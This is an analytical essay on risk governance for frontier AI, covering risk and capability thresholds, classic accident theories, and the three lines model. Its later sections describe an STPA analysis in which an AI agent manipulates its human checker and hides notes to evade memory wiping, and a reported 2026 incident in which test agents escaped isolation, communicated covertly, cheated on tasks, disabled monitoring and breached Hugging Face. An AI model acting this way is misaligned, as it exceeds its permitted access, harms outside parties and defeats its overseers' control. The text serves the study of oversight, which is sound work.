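Larger fines cannot fully correct this, because a bankrupt company cannot pay them. Whether it is fair to impose a risk also depends on more than the size of the expected loss. Workers can know about a danger and be paid for facing it, whereas neighbours may get nothing in return. HSE's upper limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set limits on AI risk, but also encourage companies to start experimenting with their own limits.

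Regulators need a way to find out what risks the public will accept. Ortwin Renn developed a three-step procedure for this. Organised groups such as companies, unions and environmental campaigners first state what matters to them. Experts then estimate how each option would perform on those criteria. Finally, randomly chosen citizens hear the evidence, question the experts and recommend an option. Each group does the task it is best placed to do, and experts cannot decide by themselves which harms count.

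Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, worries that such exercises often push people towards a single recommendation and hide their disagreements. In a study of genetically modified crops, he and Sue Mayer asked people from different sides of the debate to choose their own criteria, give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score, and weight the criteria. They then mapped which assumptions led to which rankings. A minister can see from this map whether people disagree about the facts or about what matters, but still has to decide which option to choose.

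*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) proposes something similar for AI policy. Officials and others would first agree on the rules of the discussion, then debate what an AI system would mean for society, including its benefits. Somebody accountable would then make the decision. Separating the debate from the decision prevents officials from blaming the participants for the result.

Public participation has weaknesses too. A panel of a few dozen citizens may not represent everyone at risk, and the organisers influence the result by choosing the experts and the options. Some evidence about AI misuse is too dangerous to publish. Panel members also usually live in one country, although a frontier model could harm people all over the world. These are good reasons to treat a panel's advice as one source of evidence, but they don't give a company a better claim to decide.

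### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could state the thresholds as capabilities or as levels of risk. Most chose capabilities, which are easier to test but leave unspecified how much risk the company is accepting.

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to harm, and work out which capability would push the risk above the limit and which safeguards would bring it back below.

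For example, suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Analysts expect two serious attempts a year by people who could use the model, so it may raise the chance of success by no more than 1 in 20,000 per attempt. Experts estimate the effect of two possible capabilities:

| Capability | Added chance of success per attempt | Added yearly risk | Result |
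|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about one laboratory step | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Within the limit |
| Guides a beginner through every step | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 20 times the limit |

The capability threshold should lie between the two. A model with the second capability would need safeguards that cut the added risk by at least 95 percent. If analysts expected 20 attempts a year instead of two, even the first capability would exceed the risk limit. The method shows how much the threshold depends on assumptions about attackers, which remain uncertain.

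Risk thresholds also let a regulator measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. But a limit fixed in advance, like the criteria in ISO 31000, gives a company a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate different parts of the problem, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no assessor can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

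One recommendation is that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. This is reasonable because experts' estimates differ widely, but it lets a company disregard an inconvenient result. A stricter version would require the company to publish its reasons whenever it exceeds a threshold, or to get its regulator's permission first.

### Proposals for numerical limits

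Later proposals call for more precision from companies. A 2025 framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues would require each developer to state the highest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. The developer would then pair each warning level for a model's capabilities with a required level of protection, and show why the pair keeps the risk within the limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies against this standard and found that all of them defined their risk tolerance poorly, often using words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable levels of risk, but lets companies propose the levels and define them by capability.

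Applying existing limits to the worst outcomes gives very different results. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly. As a risk to each person alive, that is within HSE's tolerable region but about 50 times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. An F-N line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point would allow an event that kills eight billion people at most once in 800 billion years. As with the particle colliders, no safety argument is reliable enough to support such a figure, so anyone who proposes a limit for extinction must also say what evidence would be enough to show that a developer meets it.

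The scope of a risk limit matters as much as the number. If each release may carry a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster, and five companies each release four models a year, the total risk could reach about 1 in 500 a year. American regulators dealt with a smaller version of this problem in rocket launches. They used to limit the risk from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, and later replaced the three limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

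### Marginal risk

Many developers ask about a model's marginal risk, which is the danger it would add to what already exists. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives criminals the same help, withholding Larch's model would protect almost nobody and deprive its customers of the benefits. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They add that it should be expressed as an absolute amount, because a 5 percent increase in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent increase in shark attack deaths.

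The difficulty is choosing the baseline. It could be a world without AI, the world with today's models, or the world with the models that competitors will probably release next month. Koessler and colleagues warn that with the last baseline, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Total risk can also rise step by step when each new model is compared with those already released. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1 percent a year, and companies may release any model that adds less than 0.25 percentage points to the risk from existing models. If twelve models are then released and each adds 0.2 points, every company has kept to the rule, but the risk has risen to 3.4 percent a year. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

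A fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, would show the whole increase. But the next developer would then have to answer for risk that other companies had already created, even if its own model added none. It seems best to report both the marginal risk, which shows what one release would change, and the total risk, which shows whether society is still within its limit.

Competitors can affect a company's safeguards as well as its releases. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0, from September 2025, recommends some protections to the whole industry because they do much less good if other developers don't adopt them. Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what the others do. This reasoning has some merit, because if three companies hold equally dangerous models, thieves can steal the one with the weakest security, so expensive security at one company protects the public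 less than it seems to. But each company can use the same argument to justify waiting for the others.

Anthropic has made a similar change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

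The best argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. That could leave the public in more danger than before, even though the developer that paused would have given up a great deal. The argument depends on how much more careful that developer is than its rivals, which its own managers are in a poor position to judge.

The new rule also has a worse effect if everyone adopts it. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, and both believe their safeguards are inadequate. Both would pause under the old pledge, but the new rule doesn't require either to pause because neither has a significant lead. They could avoid this by each promising to pause if the other does, provided each could check what the other was doing.

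A public authority could instead set a limit on the total risk and divide it among developers. Dutch engineers proposed this for industrial hazards and floods, deriving the limit for each site from an acceptable level for the whole country, as TU Delft explains. For AI, the authority would have to estimate the total risk first and decide how much of it to reserve for companies that have not yet released anything. It would also need agreements with other governments, because a model released in one country can be used to attack people in another.

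## Why do organisations with risk systems still have disasters?

A limit on risk protects people only if someone notices when the organisation is about to exceed it and can make the organisation stop. After a large accident, investigators often find that somebody inside had seen the danger and that the organisation had procedures for dealing with it. Researchers disagree about why the procedures failed, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. Some blame how information moves through an organisation, some the design of the technology, and some money and deadlines.

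### Warnings that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official accident reports for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He concluded that disasters usually have a long incubation period, during which events accumulate that contradict what people believe about the hazards, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean.

One of his main cases was Aberfan, a Welsh mining village. In October 1966 a heap of mining waste slid down the mountain above it and killed 144 people, most of them children at school. The National Coal Board had built the heap on top of a spring. Other heaps nearby had already slid, and in 1963 an engineer at the local council had written to the Board about the danger to the school. The Board had detailed rules for underground safety but no policy for its waste heaps, so no official was responsible for putting these facts together.

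Turner found the same habits in many of the reports. Staff shared assumptions that made the danger hard to see, and they dismissed complaints from outsiders they thought knew less. They also dealt with some smaller, clearer problem and felt they had acted.

Turner's evidence has an important gap because he studied only disasters. Every large organisation has unanswered letters in its files, and most of those letters never lead to a death. To show that ignored warnings cause disasters, a researcher would also need to know how often organisations without disasters ignore warnings.

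### Accidents that come from the design

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that better communication would not be enough for some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to stop the sequence.

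| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Post offices | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear plants |

At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed that a signal to close a valve had been sent, and the operators wrongly took it to mean that the valve had closed. Perrow argued that small failures will sometimes combine like this in a complex system, and that tight coupling leaves people no time to work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they may be rare.

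Perrow thought management could not easily fix this. Complex systems need staff on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need staff who follow a central plan exactly. An organisation can't fully do both. Extra safety devices may not help either, because they add parts that can interact. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Perrow rated each technology's complexity and coupling by judgement and had no way to measure them, so his critics could not easily prove him wrong. He later narrowed his theory, writing that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not normal accidents, because the people in charge had not tried hard enough to prevent them.

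### Holes in the defences, and pressure on them

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded in, the ship capsized, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge, and the captain had no indicator light to show whether they were shut. Managers had turned down captains' requests for one.

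The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are *active failures*, such as falling asleep on duty. Others are *latent conditions*, such as a missing light, which managers and designers may create years before the accident. The model encourages investigators to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. But it does not help anyone find the holes beforehand, and it can suggest that the holes open independently, when one cause may open several.

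At Zeebrugge, one such cause was time pressure. A company memo had urged officers to get the ship away early. In 1997, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer (not the Norman Rasmussen who led the Reactor Safety Study), made this sort of pressure central to his explanation of accidents. He described staff as working within three boundaries. The company loses too much money if they cross the first, the work becomes too hard if they cross the second, and it becomes unsafe if they cross the third. Staff feel the effects of the first two every day, so they move away from them and towards the third.

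Layers of defence can make this drift harder to notice. If a ferry sinks only when four safeguards fail, a crew can neglect three of them for years without harm. In 1983 a sister ship had left Dover with its doors open, also because a crewman was asleep, and come to no harm.

Rasmussen's account explains why sensible people take dangerous shortcuts, but it is much harder to use before an accident, because a shortcut that saves time may simply be a better way to work. He recommended making the safety boundary visible to the people near it, which is possible only if somebody knows where it is.

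### The Challenger launch

The best-documented case of drift concerns the space shuttle. Each of its two booster rockets was built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Engineers designed the joints on the assumption that the gas would never damage a ring, but it did on the second flight, in November 1981.

Tests by engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, showed that a ring could lose more material and still seal, so the engineers judged the damage acceptable. Later flights brought more damage, and they widened the range they considered normal. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, with the joints at about 12°C, they found soot beyond some of the first rings. That July, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew. NASA formally restricted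 launches because of the joints, then waived the restriction for every flight.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall to about −8°C overnight. Thiokol's engineers prepared charts that afternoon, and 34 people in three states discussed them by telephone that evening. The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints, and recommended delaying the launch until the temperature was at least 12°C.

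Their evidence looked weak because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings. One of those flights had launched at 24°C, so damage did not seem to depend on temperature. The link with temperature appears only when the undamaged flights are included, and nobody showed that comparison during the call. All four of the coldest launches had damage, compared with three of about 20 launches at 19°C or above.

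Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA official said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation to delay, but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately, and did so for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote.

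The NASA officials who gave the final permission never heard about the dispute. Challenger lifted off the next morning at about 2°C. A joint in the right booster leaked, and 73 seconds after launch the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, asked people at NASA how likely a launch was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the 25th launch. The chance of losing a shuttle in 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000 at the managers' rate and about 22 percent at the engineers' rate. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. By the rule of three, the 24 successes before Challenger's loss ruled out only a failure rate above about 1 in 8, but managers had treated them as strong evidence of safety.

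The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years reading the records and interviewing those involved for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that staff had mostly followed the rules, although many people had concluded that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. At each formal review, engineers as well as managers had accepted slightly more damage than before because the last flight had come back safely. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the design as normal without feeling that they are breaking a rule.

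Vaughan's explanation is convincing for the years before the launch, but weaker for the night of the decision. Thiokol's engineers had not come to accept launching in such cold weather, and they said so. They felt that NASA was asking them to prove the launch unsafe, when a contractor normally had to prove it safe. Schedule pressure, as in Rasmussen's account, helps explain that reversal.

NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Most of the managers from 1986, when the shuttle Challenger was lost, had left by then, so replacing individuals was evidently not enough to prevent a second disaster.

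### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley took the opposite approach and studied organisations that seemed safer than their dangerous work would suggest. They observed air traffic controllers, a nuclear power plant and the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier crew lands jets on a short, moving deck next to fuel and weapons, and many of the sailors are about 20 years old and will leave within a few years.

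The researchers found that the crews worked differently depending on the situation. In quiet periods, orders followed rank. When many aircraft were landing, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, and several people checked the same thing. In one often-told story, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and praised the sailor publicly the next day.

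Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned such findings into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They described five habits of high-reliability organisations:

- treating small failures as signs of larger ones
- distrusting simple explanations
- paying close attention to front-line work
- preparing to recover from surprises
- letting the person with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank.

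These habits would have helped at Aberfan and before the Challenger launch. But the Berkeley group mostly studied organisations that already had good reputations, without comparing them with similar ones that had more accidents, so it is unclear which habits prevent accidents, or whether frequent practice and generous funding matter more. A carrier crew repeats the same landing thousands of times and soon learns about most mistakes, whereas an AI developer works with a new model every few months and may not learn for weeks that something has gone wrong.

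### Nuclear weapons as a test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear weapons. The weapons looked like a difficult case for Perrow's theory, because the United States had kept thousands of them for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or war.

Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought a war had begun. The command centre then learned of the mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

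Some safeguards created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so its crew could check whether a loss of contact meant an attack. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war. Sagan also found that officers played down mistakes to protect their units, so the organisation learned less from those mistakes than La Porte's group would have expected. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, and that luck had played a part.

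La Porte replied that the two theories were not rivals. His group had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident, and Perrow had never said how often accidents would happen, so both theories are compatible with decades of close calls and no accidental war. He was right, but this also means that a government can't use either theory to estimate how much danger it faces. Sagan's records are more useful for showing who caught each error and whether anyone changed the procedure afterwards.

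### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thought all these accounts put too much emphasis on things that break. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander was lost during its descent. Investigators thought the jolt of its legs unfolding had probably made its sensors signal a landing, causing the software to shut off the engines too early. The sensors and the software had both worked as designed, but the designers had not thought through how the two would interact.

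Leveson's theory, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and organisations give commands to the processes below them and receive information back. An accident happens when these commands fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because someone misunderstands the situation. Analysts use STPA, a method based on this idea, to look for dangers in advance.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an imagined AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. The agent helps researchers inside an AI company and can read the company's code and browse the web. The analysis has four steps.

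The analyst first lists losses and the conditions that could lead to them, which STPA calls hazards. Here, the loss is that the company's secret code leaks, and the hazard is that the agent sends the code to someone outside the company. The analyst then restates the hazard as a rule that the agent must not send code outside.

Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. It includes the agent, the software that monitors it, the person who checks suspicious work and the team that can shut the agent down.

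Third, the analyst takes each command and asks four questions about it. These are the answers for the command to shut the agent down:

| Question | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent is sending code out and continues |
| What if someone gives it when they shouldn't? | The team stops an agent that has done nothing wrong |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The team waits until after the agent has tried to send the code |
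| What if it lasts for the wrong time? | The agent stays off long after the team has fixed the problem |

Fourth, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. The team might delay because research managers want to finish an urgent project and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. Or it might wrongly believe closer monitoring is enough. The company can then write a safety requirement for each cause, for example that the team may shut the agent down without asking anyone.

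Mylius found other causes that a list of broken parts would miss. The agent might persuade the human checker to approve its work, or hide notes in the company's files to get round the regular wiping of its memory. A published safety argument for the same scenario had left out some of these causes.

This was a limited trial. Mylius worked from a published scenario rather than a real company's systems, and the safety argument was only a sketch, so gaps in it were to be expected. Nobody compared STPA with another method on the same scenario, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. STPA also gives no probabilities, so a company that lists hundreds of unsafe actions needs another way to decide which to fix first. The evidence from other industries is encouraging but mostly comes from users of STPA. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months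 found defects, and they said that knowing about these would probably have allowed the company to prevent at least four major incidents.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. (METR and Redwood are non-profits that study dangerous behaviour by AI.)

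The tests measured how well the models could attack software, so OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes other conditions that made trouble more likely. Of the 898 test tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and looked for ways to cheat instead. During earlier training, some agents had received rewards for getting round restrictions. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests.

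There were also warnings, which OpenAI sets out in a technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the tests and the message board | On-call staff advised that the tests need not stop |
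| 5 July | After a system failure, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and repaired it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face was breached | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked them to the breach the next day |

OpenAI has admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed these warnings or failed to act on them.

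OpenAI says it has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also adding separate layers of isolation so that a single failure does not give access to the internet.

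OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI revised the monitoring after studying this incident, and a known pattern is easier to detect than a new one. No one outside the company has confirmed its account of its own decisions. The outside investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its response, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

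### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

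The complaint also says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed attacks. The state wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

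OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

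The two sides disagree about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it found out only when Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, OpenAI says that it made the connection itself, after its own alert, and then informed Hugging Face.

### Which explanations fit?

Turner's account fits the published facts best. One team knew in May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the July failure did not understand what that meant. Staff then repaired the failed service, a clear and limited problem, and restarted the tests.

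Perrow's theory only partly fits. Agents that were supposed to be isolated affected one another through a service meant for something else, which is the kind of interaction he had in mind. But the system was not tightly coupled before the breach. More than six weeks passed between the first observation and the attack on Hugging Face, and staff could have stopped the tests at any point without endangering anyone. The breach was therefore not inevitable in Perrow's sense. But once the attack began, events moved much faster than the response.

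Reason's picture of layers also applies, but the layers were not independent. Unlike the sea at Zeebrugge, the agents were looking for holes, and an extra layer adds less protection if the agents can switch it off. The Associated Press reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

There is less evidence for Vaughan's explanation. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem across the field, and its staff may have come to see strange behaviour in tests as another example of it. But to show that deviance had become normal, an investigator would need records of staff accepting slightly worse behaviour from models each time, as Vaughan had for the O-rings. The on-call staff's reasons for letting the tests continue on 27 June would be especially useful, but OpenAI has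 not explained them in detail.

Rasmussen's explanation applies here only if commercial pressure influenced these decisions. California alleges that it did, but the company's reports neither confirm nor rule this out. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during tests. This weakens an explanation based on one company's culture but is consistent with Rasmussen's, because all three companies compete with one another and may feel the same pressure. Internal messages disclosed in the lawsuit could help settle whether that pressure affected the decisions.

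Mylius's analysis, published the year before the breach, comes closest to a prediction. The dangers it lists include a team delaying the shutdown of an agent, and an agent leaving notes where designers expected only ordinary files. It does not list hundreds of agents working together, and a list long enough to include most dangers will usually contain something close to what happened. The match is a reason to try STPA inside a company, but it does not prove that STPA would have prevented the breach.

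All these judgements benefit from hindsight. The reports do not include how many other alerts OpenAI's staff received that summer, or how many were false. Letting the tests continue on 27 June looks careless if there were only three others, but more like an ordinary mistake if there were 3,000. In that case, the remedy would be better alerts rather than more careful staff.

On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to show that the launch was dangerous. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts reverses that burden of proof by requiring staff to pause unless they can show that an alert is false. The clearest test of whether they follow the rule will be an alert that arrives just before an important deadline, when pausing would be expensive.

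## Who should check the people who take the risks?

A rule that staff must pause after a severe alert does little good if the manager who wants to meet the deadline also decides whether to apply it. Large companies usually have someone else do the checking, and many of them, including most big banks, divide the work according to the three lines model.

### The three lines

The first line is the people who take risks in their work and are responsible for controlling them. At Larch, they include the researchers who train models and the managers who decide when to release them. The second line is specialists in risk, security or compliance who set common methods, watch the results and challenge the first line's decisions. The third line is internal audit. Its staff work for the company, but they check the other two lines and report to the board.

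For example, engineers install and maintain Larch's limit on outgoing data. The risk team asks whether one megabyte a second is low enough and looks at the daily totals. An internal auditor then tries to copy a harmless two-terabyte file to test whether the limit holds and whether anyone notices.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) promoted this scheme in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". It revised the model in July 2020 and dropped the word "defense", because managing risk should also help an organisation reach its goals. The new version sets out the board's duties and describes roles instead of departments, so one person in a small company may do both first-line and second-line work. The only strict separation the IIA kept is internal audit's independence from management.

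Four offices do most of the checking in a large company:

| Office | Main job | Who can usually dismiss them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | Leads the second line, compares risks across the company and challenges managers' plans | The chief executive, in some companies only with the board's consent |
| Head of internal audit | Tests whether controls and risk management work | The board or its audit committee |
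| Board risk committee | Advises the board on limits and questions managers about them | Shareholders, who elect the directors |
| External auditor | Gives an outside opinion, normally on the accounts | Shareholders or the audit committee |

The external auditor is outside all three lines. An ordinary audit covers the company's finances, so a clean opinion on Larch's accounts is no evidence that anyone has checked its models.

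### The path of one warning

Suppose an engineer at Larch discovers the administrator's account that can defeat all three barriers. Splitting the account's powers would delay the release by a month. Her warning has to pass through five conversations to reach the board's risk committee.

| Who tells whom | How the warning can stop there |
|---|---|
| Engineer to team leader | His bonus depends on the release date, and he asks her to raise it again afterwards |
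| Team leader to risk team | The risk team doesn't understand the system and accepts his assurance that the account is safe |
| Risk team to chief risk officer | A summary merges the warning with nine others as "access control: medium" |
| Chief risk officer to chief executive | The chief executive considers it a technical detail that directors need not see |
| Chief executive to risk committee | It comes last on a long agenda, and the directors ask only whether someone is dealing with it |

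The warning can fail to reach the directors even if nobody in this table lies. If each of the five conversations succeeds 80 percent of the time, the warning gets through all of them about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If the engineer also has a second route, through internal audit straight to the directors, and it works half the time, the chance that at least one route succeeds rises to about 66 percent.

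That calculation assumes the routes are independent. A chief executive who sets the head of audit's pay and budget can block both, which is a common-cause failure like the administrator's account.

### An overruled risk function

The British bank HBOS had three lines of defence on paper. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, warned that the bank was selling products too fast for its controls to cope. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. Moore said he was dismissed for his warnings, which Crosby denied. According to Moore, the new group risk director came from sales and had never worked as a risk manager. HBOS asked KPMG, which also earned fees as the bank's external auditor, to investigate Moore's allegations. KPMG did not uphold them.

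The bank HBOS failed in autumn 2008, and a rival took it over with government support. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that the central risk function had low status and that the lending divisions held most of the power. Successive risk directors had lacked experience in risk management and had expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. A risk director in that position has good reason not to annoy the people running the divisions.

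Moore's story alone does not prove that listening to him would have saved HBOS. He had warned mainly about sales to ordinary customers. The largest losses, about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011, came from lending to companies, much of it for commercial property. The commission's finding is stronger evidence because the weakness it describes affected the whole bank.

International standards for banks now limit a chief executive's power to dismiss a troublesome risk officer. In 2015 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, issued guidance that requires the board or its risk committee to approve the removal of a chief risk officer. The bank should also announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

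### Objections to the model

The same parliamentary commission criticised the three lines model later in 2013. It thought the model had blurred responsibilities, given banks a misplaced sense of security and left risk staff without the standing to challenge the people who made money.

First- and second-line roles are hard to keep separate. A risk team that helps to design a safeguard will later be checking its own work, and the 2020 revision lets companies combine the two roles. The IIA argues that specialists who never work with the first line won't understand it, and that an independent third line can check them both. This is reasonable for a small charity, but less reassuring at a company whose experiments can harm strangers and whose internal auditors may not review a decision until months after it was made.

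Defenders of the model can also fairly say that HBOS applied it badly, since the bank never gave its risk staff the authority they needed. But even a company that follows the model closely can have a chief risk officer who can only advise. The right to stop something has to come from a separate rule. Larch could, for example, forbid any release until the risk committee has heard the chief risk officer's objections without the chief executive in the room.

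The third complaint is that teams duplicate work. Three teams may ask the same engineer for the same evidence while each assumes that another has examined the hardest part. The usual remedy, called combined assurance, is a single map showing which team checks each risk and which risks nobody checks. But three favourable reports that all rely on the same test provide little more assurance than one.

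### Three lines for AI developers

Jonas Schuett has made the fullest case for using the three lines of defense model at AI companies. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) puts research and product teams in the first line, risk and compliance specialists in the second, and internal audit in the third. Schuett expected this to close gaps between teams, expose risk practices that don't work, and help directors oversee managers.

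A second article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, focused on the third line. Directors who hear about risk only from the chief executive cannot easily tell whether what they hear is accurate. Internal auditors could give them a separate account, and could receive reports from employees who are afraid to complain to their managers. Schuett acknowledged that audit slows work down, that senior managers may win the auditors over, and that audit works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. He called internal audit an obvious first step that might not be sufficient.

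His argument rests on experience in other industries, because no AI developer had tested the model in public. Skill may be the biggest obstacle, since the people best able to judge a frontier model's safeguards are often the ones who built them. An auditor who hopes to join their team next year is in much the same position as the risk directors at HBOS. The word "safety" can also mislead, because a team that builds safeguards belongs to the first line, however cautious its members are, and somebody else should check its work.

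### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers follow the three lines model closely. The middle column below summarises the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

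| Layer | What each company promises | Nearest part of the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use, and to keep it from hacking other systems | First line |
| 2 | An internal team to ensure that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Second line, internal audit, or a mixture |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | External audit |
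| 4 | An independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed | The board |

The second layer is the least clear. Internal auditors normally leave repairs to managers so that they never judge their own work, but the accord gives the internal team both auditing and repairs. It also does not require the team to report only to the board, although the fourth layer provides for reports from "internal and external auditors".

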